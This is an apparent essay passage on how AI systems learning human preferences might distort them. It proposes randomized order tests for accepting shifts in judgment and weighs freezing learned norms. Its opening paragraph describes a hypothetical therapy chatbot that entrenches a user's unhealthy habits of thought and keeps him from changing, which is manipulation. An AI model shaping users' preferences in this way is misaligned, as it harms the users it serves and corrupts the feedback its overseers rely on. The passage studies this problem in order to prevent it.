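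Carroll and colleagues call a version of this problem *reward lock-in*. They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. It then encourages those habits, which he would otherwise have come to question. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because the chatbot has kept him from changing and he will give the same answers.

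AI might also help people notice their mistakes, so throwing out every rating that a chatbot had a part in would mean throwing out what they learned too.

One reply is that a protected record doesn't stop anyone from changing their mind. Developers can collect new judgments every year from people who have argued with friends, read books and lived through events, but haven't discussed the question with the model. This is close to another option Carroll and colleagues consider, which is to count the preferences people would have had without the system. This approach allows only for moral progress that people make without the AI's help. Their judgments can also get worse without the AI, through propaganda or fashion.

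A better approach is to accept changes in judgment that pass a fair test. Developers could randomly assign people to hear a chatbot argue for strictness or for leniency, then tell both groups what the chatbot was doing, let each hear the other side, and ask everyone to judge again. Suppose the average rating was 5.0 at first. If both groups end at about 6.0, the order of the arguments made no difference, and developers have some reason to think that people learned something. If one group ends at 6.0 and the other at 4.5, the result depends on which argument people heard first, and the change shouldn't go into the training data. The test would miss an error that both groups shared because the chatbot left out the same important fact. It also takes much more time than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

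Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as a fair test, and data on people's preferences can't settle that. Kanwal and Tran note that schools and public health campaigns already try to shape what people want, and that many of us think they should. Societies have had to decide which of these attempts are legitimate, and they will have to do the same for AI.

An AI may also need to freeze its picture of a group's norms at some point. The agents that Vinitsky and colleagues trained cooperated well only if they stopped updating that picture after a certain point. When they kept updating it, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that, once punishment had eliminated a behaviour, the agents saw no more examples of it and forgot that the group disapproved. But freezing would preserve whichever norm the group had, whether it favoured red berries or blue.

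Developers could compromise by keeping a model's learned values fixed between scheduled reviews and adopting only the changes that pass the test. They would still need the judgments people made before talking with the model, even if those were mistaken, because otherwise nobody would know that the average had been 5.0 or that it had changed.
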